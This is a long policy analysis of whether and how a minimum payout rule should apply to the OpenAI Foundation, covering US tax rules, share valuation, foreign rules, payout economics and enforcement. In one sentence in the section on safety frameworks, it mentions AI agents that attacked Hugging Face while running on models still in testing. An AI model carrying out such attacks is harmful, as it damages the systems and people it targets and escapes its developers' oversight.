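The extra year can hurt a foundation with a volatile asset. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation's assets averaged $167 billion in one year and then fell by 80%. It would still owe about $8.35 billion, a quarter of its remaining assets. The 10%-a-year sales schedule would protect it, because at a steady share price it raises about $14 billion a year, well above the minimum payout.

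A foundation can also count money that it sets aside for a specific project and will pay within five years. It must convince the tax authorities that setting the money aside suits the project better than paying immediately, as it might for a long clinical trial. OpenAI's $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience would not qualify as it stands, because it names broad fields and gives no dates.

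New foundations can use an easier test for set-asides. Over the four years after the year it was created, a foundation must pay out at least the sum of 20% of the first year's required amount, 40% of the second's, 60% of the third's and 80% of the fourth's. It can set aside the rest for specific projects. If the requirement were a steady $8.35 billion a year, the foundation would have to pay out $16.7 billion over the four years, half of the full total. The OpenAI nonprofit dates from 2015, so it could hardly claim to be new. But it was tiny until October 2025, so a rule written for it could sensibly include a similar gradual start.

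### What happens when a foundation misses the floor

A foundation that misses the deadline owes a tax of 30% of the unpaid amount, and again each year that amount stays unpaid. If it still has not made the payout when the tax authorities assess the tax or send formal notice of it, it owes a further 100%. Paying the tax does not reduce the payout it owes.

An example in the regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, uses the old tax rate of 15%. A foundation had not distributed $40,000 of its 1981 payout by the start of 1983, so it owed $6,000 in tax. A year later it still had $10,000 left and owed another $1,500, and it faced a further $10,000 tax if it kept the money until September 1984. At the current rate of 30%, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* as of February 2026, the first two taxes would be $12,000 and $3,000. If the OpenAI Foundation were subject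 to the minimum payout and paid nothing towards an $8.35 billion requirement, the first tax would be about $2.5 billion.

The best-known recent shortfalls are those of the Musk Foundation, Elon Musk's private foundation. Press reports based on its tax returns put the amount left unpaid at $234 million at the end of 2022, $421 million at the end of 2023 and about $393 million at the end of 2024. The foundation still had a year to pay each amount, so many readers were wrong to conclude from these figures that it had broken the law.

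In 2023 the Musk Foundation gave away about $237 million. Under the rule on the order of payments, the first $234 million covered what it still had to pay out for 2022, and only $3 million counted towards 2023. It gave about $474 million in 2024, which covered the rest of the 2023 requirement with about $53 million left over. On these figures it met each deadline and owed no penalty. If it had given nothing in 2024, the first tax would have been about $126 million.

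A foundation can repeat this pattern indefinitely, still paying out the 5% every year but always a year late, which keeps one extra year's payout invested. This is a modest advantage for a foundation that plans to last forever, but a real drawback for a charity that thinks the next few years of AI development matter most.

The Musk Foundation also shows that a minimum payout does little to control where the money goes. More than half of its 2023 grants went to a Texas nonprofit that people close to Musk had set up to build schools. Such a gift can be lawful and may do a lot of good, but the recipient is hardly the independent charity most people imagine when they hear that a billionaire's foundation has met its minimum.

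### The OpenAI Foundation's grants against the floor

An asset that a foundation owns for part of a year counts toward the minimum payout only for that part. The OpenAI Foundation received its equity and warrant on 28 October 2025, so they would have counted for only 65 days of that year. If the rights it held earlier were valued at zero, it would have had to pay out about $1.5 billion for 2025, or $1.2 billion without the warrant, by the end of 2026.

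| Period | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Payout a private foundation would owe, due by the end of 2026 | about $1.5 billion |
| 2025 | Grants the Foundation made | about $41 million |
| Year from March 2026 | Planned spending | at least $1 billion |
| Eight months to December 2026 | Grants approved | $1 billion |
| Eight months to December 2026 | Grants paid | several hundred million dollars |
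| 2026 | Payout a private foundation would owe on $200 billion, due by the end of 2027 | about $10 billion |

The Foundation would therefore probably miss even the small first-year requirement. The approved grants would not help yet, because a grant counts as payout only once the Foundation pays it.

The nonprofit could fairly reply that 14 months is too short to build a large grantmaker, and its giving has grown. According to Beaty, its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018, when it was still a research lab, to $3.3 million in 2019, when it set up the for-profit business. In 2025, the year it became one of the richest charities in the world, it gave away less than it had spent in 2018.

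The published grant totals come to roughly $290 million of the $1 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $9.5 million for community organisations, on top of the grants made in 2025. The Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 163 nonprofits in October 2026. In April the Foundation was finalising more than $100 million in grants for research on Alzheimer's disease, according to crypto.news, and by June more than $130 million for AI resilience. The rest of the $1 billion presumably includes its contribution to the jobs programme RAISE US.

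News reports described the March announcement as a pledge to grant $1 billion, but Taylor wrote that the Foundation "expects to invest" that much. The difference would matter under section 4942. A grant to a university counts toward the minimum payout, as does a cheap loan to a vaccine maker that no bank would fund, but buying a stake in a biotech company for the return does not.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted in December that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would grant the $25 billion, and it does not appear to have said so since. Granting the full amount would take 25 years at $1 billion a year, or three years at the 5% floor.

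Not For Private Gain points out that $1 billion is less than 1% of a stake worth close to $200 billion. The share is about 0.5%, a tenth of the 5% a private foundation would have to pay out.

### Valuing shares between funding rounds

All of these figures depend on the value of shares that have no public market price. For listed shares, a foundation averages monthly market values, so one unusual day makes little difference. Shares in a private company need to be valued only once a year. The foundation may choose the date, as long as it uses the same one every year, and its own employees may do the valuation.

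For a company like OpenAI, the valuation date can affect the minimum payout more than the valuation method. The Foundation's equity at the end of 2025 implied that OpenAI was worth about $539 billion, and investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026. If the Foundation kept its full 26% stake, its payout would be $7.0 billion at the lower valuation and $11.1 billion at the higher one. A foundation could not change its valuation date every year to suit itself, but its first choice of date might reduce its payout by billions of dollars.

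The price in a funding round is also an imperfect guide to a company's value. Investors in private companies often buy preferred shares, which may entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Multiplying the price of those shares by the total number of shares therefore overstates what the company is worth. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, 2020) found that the reported valuations of 135 American companies, all above $1 billion, were on average 48% above fair value. An appraiser would have to check for a similar gap at OpenAI, although the study's sample predates the AI boom and any gap would depend on the terms OpenAI's investors received.

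Appraisers commonly start with the price that investors paid in the latest funding round, estimate how much of it reflects special rights, and treat the rest as the value of an ordinary share. They can also forecast the company's profits or compare it with listed companies. American start-ups already buy appraisals like this at least once a year to set the price of employees' stock options. The Foundation could use the company's appraisal as a starting point, though a company has some reason to want a low figure, because a lower figure makes its employees' options cheaper.

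Foundations often want a discount as well, because nobody could sell $140 billion of stock quickly at the market price. The IRS's *Valuation of assets* lists three permitted grounds: the size of the block, the small number of people who hold the company's stock, and the low price a forced sale would bring. The combined discount may not exceed 10%, but discounts of 20% to 30% for shares that are hard to sell are common in estate tax cases. The full 10% discount on $167 billion would lower the payout by $835 million a year. The cap is rather harsh on a foundation that cannot sell, but a looser rule would lead to a dispute over every large holding.

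Under the regulation, the price of other shares may also have little to do with the value of a stake that gives control of a business. That would justify a higher valuation for most controlling owners' stakes. But the Foundation's control comes from its Class N stock, so its ordinary shares should not carry a premium for control.

A foundation that undervalues its assets can avoid the 30% tax by paying out the missing amount, usually within 90 days of a formal notice, if the error was not wilful and had a reasonable cause. If it valued its holdings at $140 billion and the authorities later showed that they were worth $200 billion, it would have to pay out another $3 billion. The OpenAI Foundation would have trouble meeting those conditions if it used a low appraisal just before a funding round at a much higher price, because nine of its directors would have known about the round from serving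 on the company's board. The simplest safeguard would be an independent appraiser, hired by the Foundation alone, who must update the value after every funding round or large share sale and average the results over the year.

### Paying in shares

A foundation can give away shares instead of cash and count them at their market value on the day of the gift, which removes much of the valuation problem. If the price is the same when the foundation values its stake and when it makes the gift, 5% of the value is 5% of the shares, whether the company is worth $500 billion or $1 trillion. For the OpenAI Foundation, that would be about 1.3% of the company each year.

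The method also avoids the 1.39% tax on gains, because giving shares to charity is not a sale. On $8.35 billion of shares with a negligible original cost, this saves about $116 million.

Granting shares instead of cash leaves the grantee with the difficulty of selling them. A food bank cannot pay its staff with OpenAI stock, and the company may have to approve any transfer or sale. If the food bank receives shares valued at $10 million and can sell them only at a 25% discount, the Foundation counts $10 million toward its minimum payout, but the food bank gets only $7.5 million. An inflated appraisal would widen this gap, because it would raise the credit for each share as well as the minimum payout. A large university or medical charity could manage the risk, but holding the shares would give it a financial interest in OpenAI, which is awkward if its researchers study the company's products.

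A rule could deal with this by counting unlisted shares toward the minimum payout only when the grantee sells them, and only at the sale price. This would also stop a foundation from claiming $8 billion of credit for moving stock into a donor-advised fund that keeps it.

### How other countries calculate the floor

Some countries, including the United States, base the minimum payout on a charity's assets, and others base it on income. The table applies the main 2025 rules to the OpenAI Foundation. It assumes the foundation's assets were worth $167 billion at the end of 2025 and ignores the small sums it held before the restructuring.

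| Country | Required payout | What the calculation uses | OpenAI Foundation's bill for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3.5% of the first C$1 million and 5% of the rest | Average assets over the previous 24 months | $1.0 billion to $4.2 billion |
| Australia | 5% for private giving funds, 4% for public ones | Net assets at the end of the previous financial year | $8.35 billion or $6.7 billion |
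| Sweden | Roughly 80% of income, usually judged over about five years | Dividends and interest, but not gains on shares | Almost nothing |
| Italy, for banking foundations | At least half of the income left after costs, taxes and a compulsory reserve | Yearly income | Almost nothing |

Canada's range is wide because a charity chooses how many times to measure its assets during the 24 months, from two to eight. Only the last measurement would come after the restructuring, so the average would be an eighth of $167 billion with eight measurements and half with two. Averaging works well for a charity whose wealth rises and falls, but it is slow to reflect a sudden, lasting gain.

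Canada's rule has one large advantage over the American one. It applies to all registered charities with more than a small amount of investments, so a charity cannot avoid it by showing broad public support. If the OpenAI Foundation were a Canadian registered charity, it would already be subject to a minimum payout.

Australia's method is simpler because a fund knows on the first day of the year how much it must give. But if its assets are valued at the top of a boom, it could struggle to meet the requirement after prices fall. Australian funds generally cannot meet the requirement by giving to one another, which closes most of the loophole that donor-advised funds create in America. In 2025 the government consulted on a single, higher rate for both types of fund and on letting them spread their payouts over three years.

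An income test suits foundations whose companies pay steady dividends, such as the Wallenberg family's foundations in Sweden. It never forces them to sell shares, and nobody has to value the company. But OpenAI pays no dividends, so the test would require almost nothing of the OpenAI Foundation, however valuable its stake became. The Foundation also chooses the company's board, which decides whether to pay a dividend, so the Foundation would in effect set its own minimum payout.

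Until 1982, the United States combined the two approaches by requiring a private foundation to pay out its income or the minimum based on its assets, whichever was higher. Congress then dropped the income requirement, which had forced foundations with high-yielding bonds to pay out far more than 5% in years of high inflation. Only the asset-based minimum would make much difference to OpenAI.

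## How high the payout floor should be

Congress set the American floor of 5% through political bargaining, not systematic research, as Deep and Frumkin point out in *The Foundation Payout Puzzle* (2001). The Treasury suggested 3% to 3.5% in 1965. The 1969 Act set the rate at 6%, and Congress cut it to 5% in 1976. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Private Foundations and the 5 Percent Payout Rule*, lawmakers justified the original 6% by assuming that foundations could earn 8% a year. At that return, a foundation that pays out 6% grows by about 1.5% a year. It keeps its real value only if inflation stays below that, and in 1969 American prices were rising by more than 5% a year.

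### What a floor is for

A gift to a foundation can cut the donor's tax bill at once, even if the money doesn't reach a working charity for decades. Gary (2019), in *Private Foundations and Spending Rules*, traces the payout floor to concern about this delay, which lawyers call warehousing. If a donor saves $35 million in tax by giving a foundation $100 million, and the fund stays that size, a 5% annual payout takes seven years to match the lost tax revenue.

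Congress had tried a vaguer rule in 1950, under which a foundation could lose its tax exemption for accumulating an "unreasonable" amount of income. Officials could hardly enforce such a vague standard, and foundations could also escape it by holding assets that rose in value without producing income, as OpenAI's shares do now. Gary cites a 1962 survey in which only about a quarter of foundations gave away as much as their annual income.

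The OpenAI Foundation's wealth came mostly from a restructuring, so few donors took deductions for it. But the public still subsidises the Foundation through its tax exemption. If an ordinary company sold a $200 billion stake like the Foundation's, which originally cost almost nothing, it would owe about $42 billion in federal tax.

A floor also limits how far directors can act on their wish to preserve the fund. Deep and Frumkin interviewed 34 trustees, presidents and financial managers of foundations. One trustee explained that benchmarks make it easy to judge a fund manager, while staff claims about what grants achieve are very hard to assess. Boards therefore tend to concentrate on growing the endowment. A larger endowment also brings prestige and higher pay. Presidents of foundations with more than $1 billion earned about $350,000 on average, compared with $120,000 at foundations with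 $100 million.

Brian Galle, a law professor at Georgetown, found more direct evidence in tax returns. In *The Quick Spending and the Dead* (2021), he reports that payout rates fall by about 7% once a foundation's last living donor dies, which would take a rate of 6% down to 5.6%. Overhead rises by about 12% relative to grants. These changes are modest, but we would expect them if managers care more than donors about keeping the institution going. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's directors have an extra reason to keep its assets, because they also run the company whose shares they would have to sell.

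### What 5% and 10% payouts do to a fund

A simple formula shows how a payout rate affects a fund that receives no new gifts:

assets next year = assets now × (1 + return) × (1 − payout rate)

A foundation that pays out 5% of its assets a year needs an annual return of 5.3% to keep those assets steady before inflation. If it pays out 10%, it needs 11.1%. The table covers ten years, starting with a $200 billion stake.

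| Share price | Payout rate | Left after ten years | Given away over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 20% a year | 5% | $741 billion | $232 billion |
| Rises 20% a year | 10% | $432 billion | $348 billion |
| Stays flat | 5% | $120 billion | $80 billion |
| Stays flat | 10% | $70 billion | $130 billion |
| Falls 70% in the first year, then stays flat | 5% | $36 billion | $24 billion |
| Falls 70% in the first year, then stays flat | 10% | $21 billion | $39 billion |

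With strong growth, a foundation's assets more than double even if it pays out 10% a year. If the 70% fall comes in the tenth year rather than earlier, the foundation ends with the same assets but will have given away much more, $76 billion at the 5% rate or $125 billion at the 10% rate. A crash cannot destroy money already given away, which is a good reason for a high floor when the whole fund is in one company's shares.

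Defenders of a low floor reply that foundations that pay out a smaller share eventually give more each year. *Perpetuity or Bust*, a guide by Mintz and Hagle, two lawyers at the MacArthur Foundation, cites a study that applied different payout rates to market returns from 1950 to 1998. By the 19th year, a foundation that paid 5% was giving more each year than one that paid 6%. It would take 19 years whatever the returns were, because both foundations earn the same return and it cancels out. By the same calculation, a foundation that pays 10% gives more than one that pays 5% in each of the first 13 years. If both started in 2027, the one paying 10% would give more every year until 2040, and few people who work on AI would care more about what happens after that.

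Volatility lowers compound growth, so it makes any payout rate harder to sustain. *Investing with Purpose* (Binfarè and Zimmerschied, 2023) cites a rule of thumb that a diversified fund with 15% volatility needs an average return of 6.1% after inflation to sustain a 5% payout, while a single stock with 50% volatility needs 17.5%. The usual argument that a foundation can pay out 5% forever therefore barely applies to one that holds a single stock.

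Binfarè and Zimmerschied also simulated 10,000 futures for each of several diversified portfolios with a 5% payout. After 25 years, a foundation that held only bonds had kept its real value in 16% of the simulations. One with a large share of hedge funds and private equity had kept it in 63%. For foundations planning over a century, the best spending rate was almost always below 5%. It was higher over shorter periods and for more urgent causes. These results are decent evidence against a much higher floor for every foundation, but weak evidence about a charity whose purpose is to influence a technology still being developed.

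### Whether the floor becomes a ceiling

Deep and Frumkin argue that foundations treat the minimum as a target. They collected tax returns from 1972 to 1996 for 290 foundations, including some that were large in 1970 but had since declined, so the results would not describe only survivors. The 169 foundations with at least ten years of data earned an average of 7.62% a year and paid out 4.97%. Their payout rate barely moved when Congress changed the rules, even though they worked on very different problems.

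The clustering is striking, but the study cannot show that the floor lowered giving, because it has no comparison group of foundations without one. The 1962 survey suggests that many would have given less without a floor. Inflation, which averaged about 5.5% a year over the period, also makes the gap between returns and payouts look less miserly. If the 7.62% return is before inflation, the average foundation was shrinking in real terms.

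Deep and Frumkin partly blame the tax on investment income. At the time, a foundation paid 2%, or 1% if it gave at least its average rate for the past five years plus a small extra amount. In their example, a foundation that always pays out 5% gives 5.01% in a single good year and then returns to 5%. That one year raises its average, so it misses the lower tax rate in every later year. At a 7% annual discount rate, this cuts the value of its lifetime giving by almost 4%.

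The tax also created an odd incentive, which Sansing and Yetman identified in *Governing private foundations using the tax law* (2006). Some foundations just below the threshold for the lower rate could have saved more in tax than the extra grants would have cost. *The Failure of Private Foundations to Anticipate Distribution Shortfalls*, a 2012 survey that builds on their work, describes one that could have saved $15,613 by giving another $318. Such mistakes are evidence against the idea that foundations plan their payouts around the tax, though they may show only that some are poorly run. Congress has since removed the incentive. A flat rate of 1.39% replaced the two rates in 2020, according to the IRS's *Domestic Private Foundations, Tax Year 2022* (2026).

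More recent figures point in both directions:

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| IRS, tax year 2022 | The median payout was 5.71% |
| NCFP's *More Family Foundations are Paying More than Five Percent Annually* | 25% of family foundations spent the minimum in the 2025 study, down from 38% in 2015 |
| Flannery (2023), in *The 5 Percent Foundation Payout Requirement May Be a Floor* | Most foundations stay close to 5%, and the largest are unlikely to give much more |
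| Cambridge Associates' *Foundation Annual Investment Pool Returns* | Most foundations that stated an objective aimed to meet the minimum or slightly exceed it |
| Arcot (2026), in *Philanthropy’s best-kept secret* | The average is near 7%, but 17 of the 40 largest foundations averaged less than 5% over five years |

The 2022 median probably overstates any change in behaviour, because share prices fell that year and the same grants became a larger percentage of foundations' assets. The 17 large foundations did not necessarily break the law. A foundation can pay a year late, so if its assets grow by 10% a year, a payment of 5% of last year's assets is only about 4.5% of this year's.

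Size seems to explain most of the disagreement. Many small foundations pass on a living donor's gifts soon after receiving them, which raises the average payout rate, while large ones fund their grants from an endowment and stay near the minimum. The OpenAI Foundation looks much more like the large ones. Under a 5% floor, it could well pay out no more than 5%, but that would still be ten times the 0.5% it plans to spend.

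Deep and Frumkin suggest that abolishing the floor might force each board to think about what payout rate its mission needs. They admit that foundations might give less instead. The OpenAI Foundation is already free to set its own rate, and it has not published a target or its reasoning for one.

Galle, by contrast, wants a higher floor. In *Pay It Forward?* (2016), he uses more than 200,000 yearly records from foundations and finds that they earned about twice as much as earlier studies funded by the foundation industry had claimed. He concludes that Congress could require a much higher payout. But those returns came from an unusually good period for American shares, and a high floor may encourage foundations to take more risk. Binfarè and Zimmerschied found that when the yield on Treasury bonds fell by one percentage point, foundations moved about 0.7 percentage points more of their assets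 into shares. Those already giving well above the minimum moved less. OpenAI's directors could argue that they must keep a fast-growing stock to afford a 10% payout.

### Why AI might make early grants worth more

These studies are mostly about how a foundation can keep giving for a very long time. Some people who expect advanced AI within a few years think this is the wrong aim. A grant for safety research in 2027 might influence how companies build the technology, while a much larger grant in 2035 might come too late.

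Let *r* be the yearly return on the shares and *h* the chance that useful grants stop being possible during the year. If a dollar does the same good in either year while grants still work, waiting pays only if

(1 + *r*) × (1 − *h*) > 1.

The shares must return more than 25% a year to make waiting worthwhile if *h* is 20%, but only just above 2% if *h* is 2%. Some of the Foundation's board members may not expect AGI soon, but Not For Private Gain quotes Sam Altman as expecting that by the end of 2026 OpenAI will have an internal system he would call AGI. Someone who believes that should find it hard to defend a payout of 0.5%. AGI would not make every grant useless, though, and some safety problems may become clear only once it exists.

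When the Foundation announced its $1 billion plan in March 2026, some critics argued that it was too small whatever happened to OpenAI. If the company keeps growing quickly, the Foundation will accumulate money much faster than it gives it away. If OpenAI's technology transforms the world economy, the Foundation will be immensely rich when its money matters far less. And if the shares crash, the Foundation will lose most of the money before giving it away.

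The best reply is that, under the first possibility, many grantees would rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today, and a foundation with shares in a company growing that fast could offer them the choice. But such growth also makes early giving affordable. Suppose a $200 billion stake doubles every year for five years and the Foundation gives away $20 billion at the start of each year. It ends with about $5.2 trillion, compared with $6.4 trillion if it had given nothing, and it would struggle to spend either sum well.

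In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a formal model of how quickly funders should spend. Each year, funders choose how much to invest and how much to spend on research and influence, which both lose value over time. Each extra dollar spent in the same year achieves less than the one before. The user enters the odds of AGI arriving in each year, and the model searches for the spending plan that leaves funders best prepared when AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and as much as 35% under some assumptions. They estimated the actual rate at 3% or less.

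That range is too wide to justify any particular legal minimum, and it depends on inputs that nobody can measure well. The model also concerned funders with far less money than the OpenAI Foundation. Spending 35% of $200 billion would mean $70 billion a year, more than AI safety organisations could use. The model supports a weaker conclusion, that a funder who thinks AGI is near should not copy the spending habits of a university endowment.

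Deep and Frumkin describe how Irene Diamond put most of her large foundation's assets into AIDS research over about ten years. Her money created the New York laboratory where David Ho helped develop the drug combinations that made the disease treatable. A foundation paying 5% a year would still have held most of that money after the worst years of the American epidemic. But Diamond is famous because the research worked, and foundations that spent everything on a cure that failed attract much less attention.

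### The case for giving more slowly

A 5% payout on $200 billion would be $10 billion a year, and few organisations know how to give away that much. Coefficient Giving, one of the most experienced funders of AI safety work, directed a little over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, and first passed $1 billion in a single year in 2025. By that standard, a plan to give $1 billion in the first year is fairly ambitious for such a new grantmaker.

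Good projects are scarce in AI safety, where a few hundred skilled people cannot become several thousand in a year, but the shortage is much less serious in global health. The best health charities can save a life for around $5,000. At that cost, $1 billion could save about 200,000 lives, although the cost per life would rise as the cheapest opportunities ran out. A payout floor applies to a foundation's total giving, so the OpenAI Foundation could meet it largely through its health programme while its safety programme grew at a sensible pace.

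Hurried giving also leads to waste. Staff with a deadline will favour large, familiar recipients, such as a university that wants a new building, over small groups that take longer to assess. Any comparison with slower giving should also count the money that a careful foundation keeps and may spend well later. If one foundation rushes out $10 billion and achieves half as much per dollar as another that gives $1 billion carefully, it does five times as much good at first, but the careful foundation still has the other $9 billion.

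Grantees can become dependent on a donor this large. If most of a field's money came from the OpenAI Foundation, researchers would hesitate to criticise OpenAI, and a fall in its share price could force many of their organisations to close at once. Larger grants paid up front would protect them better than annual renewals. The Foundation could also give money to independent grantmakers and let them choose the recipients, which would also ease the staff shortage.

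Mintz and Hagle add that future problems may be worse than today's, so money may do more good later. A version of this argument is plausible for AI, because better systems could make medical and safety research cheaper. But other donors will probably be much richer by then. If Anthropic's co-founders honour their pledges in the 2030s, for example, the OpenAI Foundation's later grants will be less necessary.

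These objections justify phasing in the floor, but they are rather weak reasons to have none. If the share price held steady, a required payout of 1% in the first year, 3% in the second and 5% in the third would come to $2 billion, $6 billion and $10 billion. This schedule would give the Foundation time to hire and let the public check whether it was on track.

State law would complicate a much higher floor. According to Galle, more than a dozen states presume that managers have failed in their duty to preserve a fund if they spend more than about 7% of it in a year. He found that these laws have slowed giving. Lawmakers who wanted a 10% floor would therefore need to deal with that presumption in those states.

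### Four designs in a boom and a crash

The simplest floor is a fixed percentage of the foundation's assets. Lawmakers could instead apply the percentage to a rolling average of past asset values, raise it when assets grow, or set a date by which the foundation must spend everything.

In the example below, a foundation's shares are worth $100 billion in the first year, $150 billion in the second and $200 billion in the third. Their value then falls by 70% to $60 billion and stays there. The table shows each year's payout, with the percentage of the stake that the foundation must sell in brackets. For simplicity, each figure is calculated as if the foundation had sold no shares in earlier years.

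| Rule | Boom, $200 billion | Crash, $60 billion | Year after, $60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the current value | $10 billion (5%) | $3 billion (5%) | $3 billion (5%) |
| 5% of last year's value | $7.5 billion (4%) | $10 billion (17%) | $3 billion (5%) |
| 5% of a three-year average | $7.5 billion (4%) | $6.8 billion (11%) | $5.3 billion (9%) |
| 5% plus a quarter of the past year's growth | $26.7 billion (13%) | $3 billion (5%) | $3 billion (5%) |
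| Everything within ten years, in equal numbers of shares | $20 billion (10%) | $6 billion (10%) | $6 billion (10%) |

A foundation that pays out a fixed percentage of its current value never has to sell more shares because the price has fallen, but if the stock falls by 70%, so do its grants. Eugene Steuerle warns in *Foundation Giving* that payouts which follow the stock market can easily run against social needs. An American foundation that pays a year late still owes a percentage of the earlier, higher value, so it must sell a sixth of its shares at the bottom. The price then has to quadruple before the remaining shares are worth what the whole stake was worth at its peak.

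Rolling averages protect grantees better. During the financial crisis, many foundations based their spending on three or five years of asset values. According to Conversations on Philanthropy, their assets fell by 17.2% in 2008, but their giving fell by only 2.1% in 2009. That giving equalled 8.1% of the previous year's assets, the highest ratio since 1985. Those foundations could sell bonds to fund their grants. A foundation that owns only one company's shares has to sell more of them while they are cheap. Over the three years in the table, it sells 24% of its stake to raise $19.6 billion.

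A rate that rises with growth raises $32.7 billion from 23% of the stake, because the foundation makes most of its sales near the top. Mark Kramer proposed a similar rule during the technology boom. In *Perpetuity the Real Issue in Payout Debate*, he estimated that his formula would have sent another $7.5 billion to charity in 1999, just before shares crashed. The example favors a rising rate, though, because the boom ends immediately. If the price had doubled again, the foundation would have sold too early.

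Growth-linked rates can also lead to unreasonably large payouts for a foundation that owns shares in a company like OpenAI, whose valuation rose 70% in about five months, from $500 billion to $852 billion. If the foundation owed 5% plus a quarter of that growth, it would have to pay out nearly 23%, or about $45 billion on a $200 billion stake. Averaging growth over several years and adjusting it for inflation, as Deep and Frumkin suggest, would help, but capping the yearly rate would help more.

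A deadline for spending all its money suits a foundation whose purpose is urgent. In 1969 the Senate rejected an amendment by Senator Albert Gore that would have limited the life of foundations to 25 years, and Congress has not seriously considered the idea since. Some donors now set their own limits. The Gates Foundation, for example, decided in 2025 to spend its fortune over the next 20 years.

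Under a deadline, the foundation must sell its shares even if the price is low near the end. Rapid growth is also a problem. If the share price rose by 20% a year after the boom year, a foundation selling equal numbers of shares over ten years would have to give away $103 billion in the last year. The OpenAI Foundation would also need money after the deadline, because its duty to supervise the company has no end date. It could keep $1 billion, and 5% of that each year would provide $50 million for engineers, lawyers and other oversight staff.

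These designs are weak largely because they use one rule for both selling shares and making grants. The law could set a separate rule for each. In the example, a foundation could sell $26.7 billion of shares in the boom year under the growth rule, grant $7.5 billion under the three-year average, and keep the other $19.2 billion in safe bonds. This reserve would cover grants totaling $12.1 billion over the next two years, so the foundation would not have to sell shares at the low price.

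## Who can impose these rules and enforce them

A payout floor or a schedule for selling shares restrains a foundation's directors only if they cannot easily repeal it. The OpenAI Foundation's board could adopt on its own every rule discussed so far. But nine of its 11 directors also run the company, and they could drop any rule as soon as it became inconvenient.

### How hard each kind of rule is to undo

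The table starts with the rules that a Delaware charity, such as the OpenAI Foundation, could undo most easily.

| Where the rule appears | Who can change it | Who can sue over a breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board policy | The board, by an ordinary vote | Nobody, unless the breach also violates a legal duty | Mostly embarrassment |
| Bylaws | Usually the board | The attorney general and usually a director | A court can cancel the decision |
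| Certificate of incorporation | A majority of the whole board, with a filing in Delaware | The attorney general and usually a director | A court can cancel the decision |
| Agreement with an attorney general | Both sides together | Either side | Whatever the agreement sets, or an order to comply |
| Court order | A judge | The parties to the case | Fines or jail for contempt |
| Statute | The legislature | The agency that the statute names | Whatever the statute sets, such as the 30% tax on a missed payout |

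The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles, and the company's legal charter is its certificate of incorporation. In the OpenAI Charter, the company promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The attorneys general made the company adopt these principles, and a lawyer in Delaware's office called this "one of the key concessions". But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation.

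OpenAI's safety policies also show why it matters which document contains a rule. Its Preparedness Framework covers models used only internally, but OpenAI can rewrite that policy at any time. In May 2026 it published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code. OpenAI can face penalties for breaking this second policy, but Not For Private Gain found it weaker than the first. It applies largely to released models, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models still in testing. A foundation's board could similarly announce a generous payout target as policy but put a much lower one in its bylaws.

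An agreement with an attorney general is harder to undo than a certificate of incorporation, because someone outside the charity has to consent. But that person is a single elected official whose successor may have other priorities. A judge will usually want evidence that circumstances have changed before lifting a court order.

The Foundation cannot repeal a statute, but it and the company can both lobby to change one. Congress has lowered the minimum payout once and written an exception to the ownership limit for Newman's Own. In 2025 Diane Papan, a member of California's State Assembly, introduced a bill to stop conversions like the one OpenAI was then planning, but that spring she replaced its text with provisions about liens on aircraft.

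A rule is strongest when it is written in several places. Federal law requires a private foundation's governing documents to include the minimum payout and the ban on self-dealing, and nearly every state supplies the wording automatically. A state attorney general can therefore enforce these rules even if the federal tax authorities don't act.

### Why members of the public usually cannot sue

A shareholder who thinks a company's directors have broken the law can often sue on the company's behalf. A charity normally has no shareholders, and courts rarely let people sue just because they might benefit from its work, so the attorney general sues for them. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

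Without this restriction, everyone who might benefit from OpenAI's mission could sue. The Foundation could then spend large sums on lawyers, and business rivals could use the courts to harass it. But the restriction leaves enforcement to a few public offices that also oversee many other charities. A 2016 survey by Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute found only about 350 full-time staff regulating charities across nearly all the states.

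A charity's directors can usually sue, but most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors would be challenging their own decisions. Donors can sometimes sue if they gave money for a specific purpose. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, took his case to trial but lost because he had sued too late.

Outsiders may find it easier to sue the company. Delaware law lets shareholders with at least 2% of a public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to weigh its public purpose. Once the company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough. A campaign group with one rich supporter could then sue OpenAI's company, but still not the Foundation.

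For now, campaigners mostly write to the attorneys general. In May 2026, *OpenAI Report Card* told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the boards lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". Such letters can point to evidence, but an attorney general is free to ignore them.

### What the memorandum lets California do

In the 2025 memorandum, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI made a list of promises in return. These are the main terms for enforcing them:

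| Subject | What the memorandum provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new company mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California | Covers only these events |
| Meetings | The Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee is available twice a year, and senior company staff four times a year | Nothing about the meetings has to be public |
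| Costs | The Foundation pays for experts who help the Attorney General | Only for reviewing an event that requires notice |
| Disputes | The state court in San Francisco decides | No fixed fine |
| Ending the agreement | Both sides must consent in writing | They do not need a court's approval |

The memorandum has no expiry date, so OpenAI cannot wait for it to lapse. But its only parties are the Attorney General and the nonprofit, even though most of the promises are about how the company will behave. California would therefore probably have to enforce them through the nonprofit's control of the company. A deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company signed for the nonprofit.

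The right to notice does not let the Attorney General veto a plan. He would have 21 days to study it and ask a court to stop it, whereas Delaware took more than a year to review the restructuring. He could get more time if the notice left out material facts, because such a notice does not count as filed and the 21 days start only when he has those facts.

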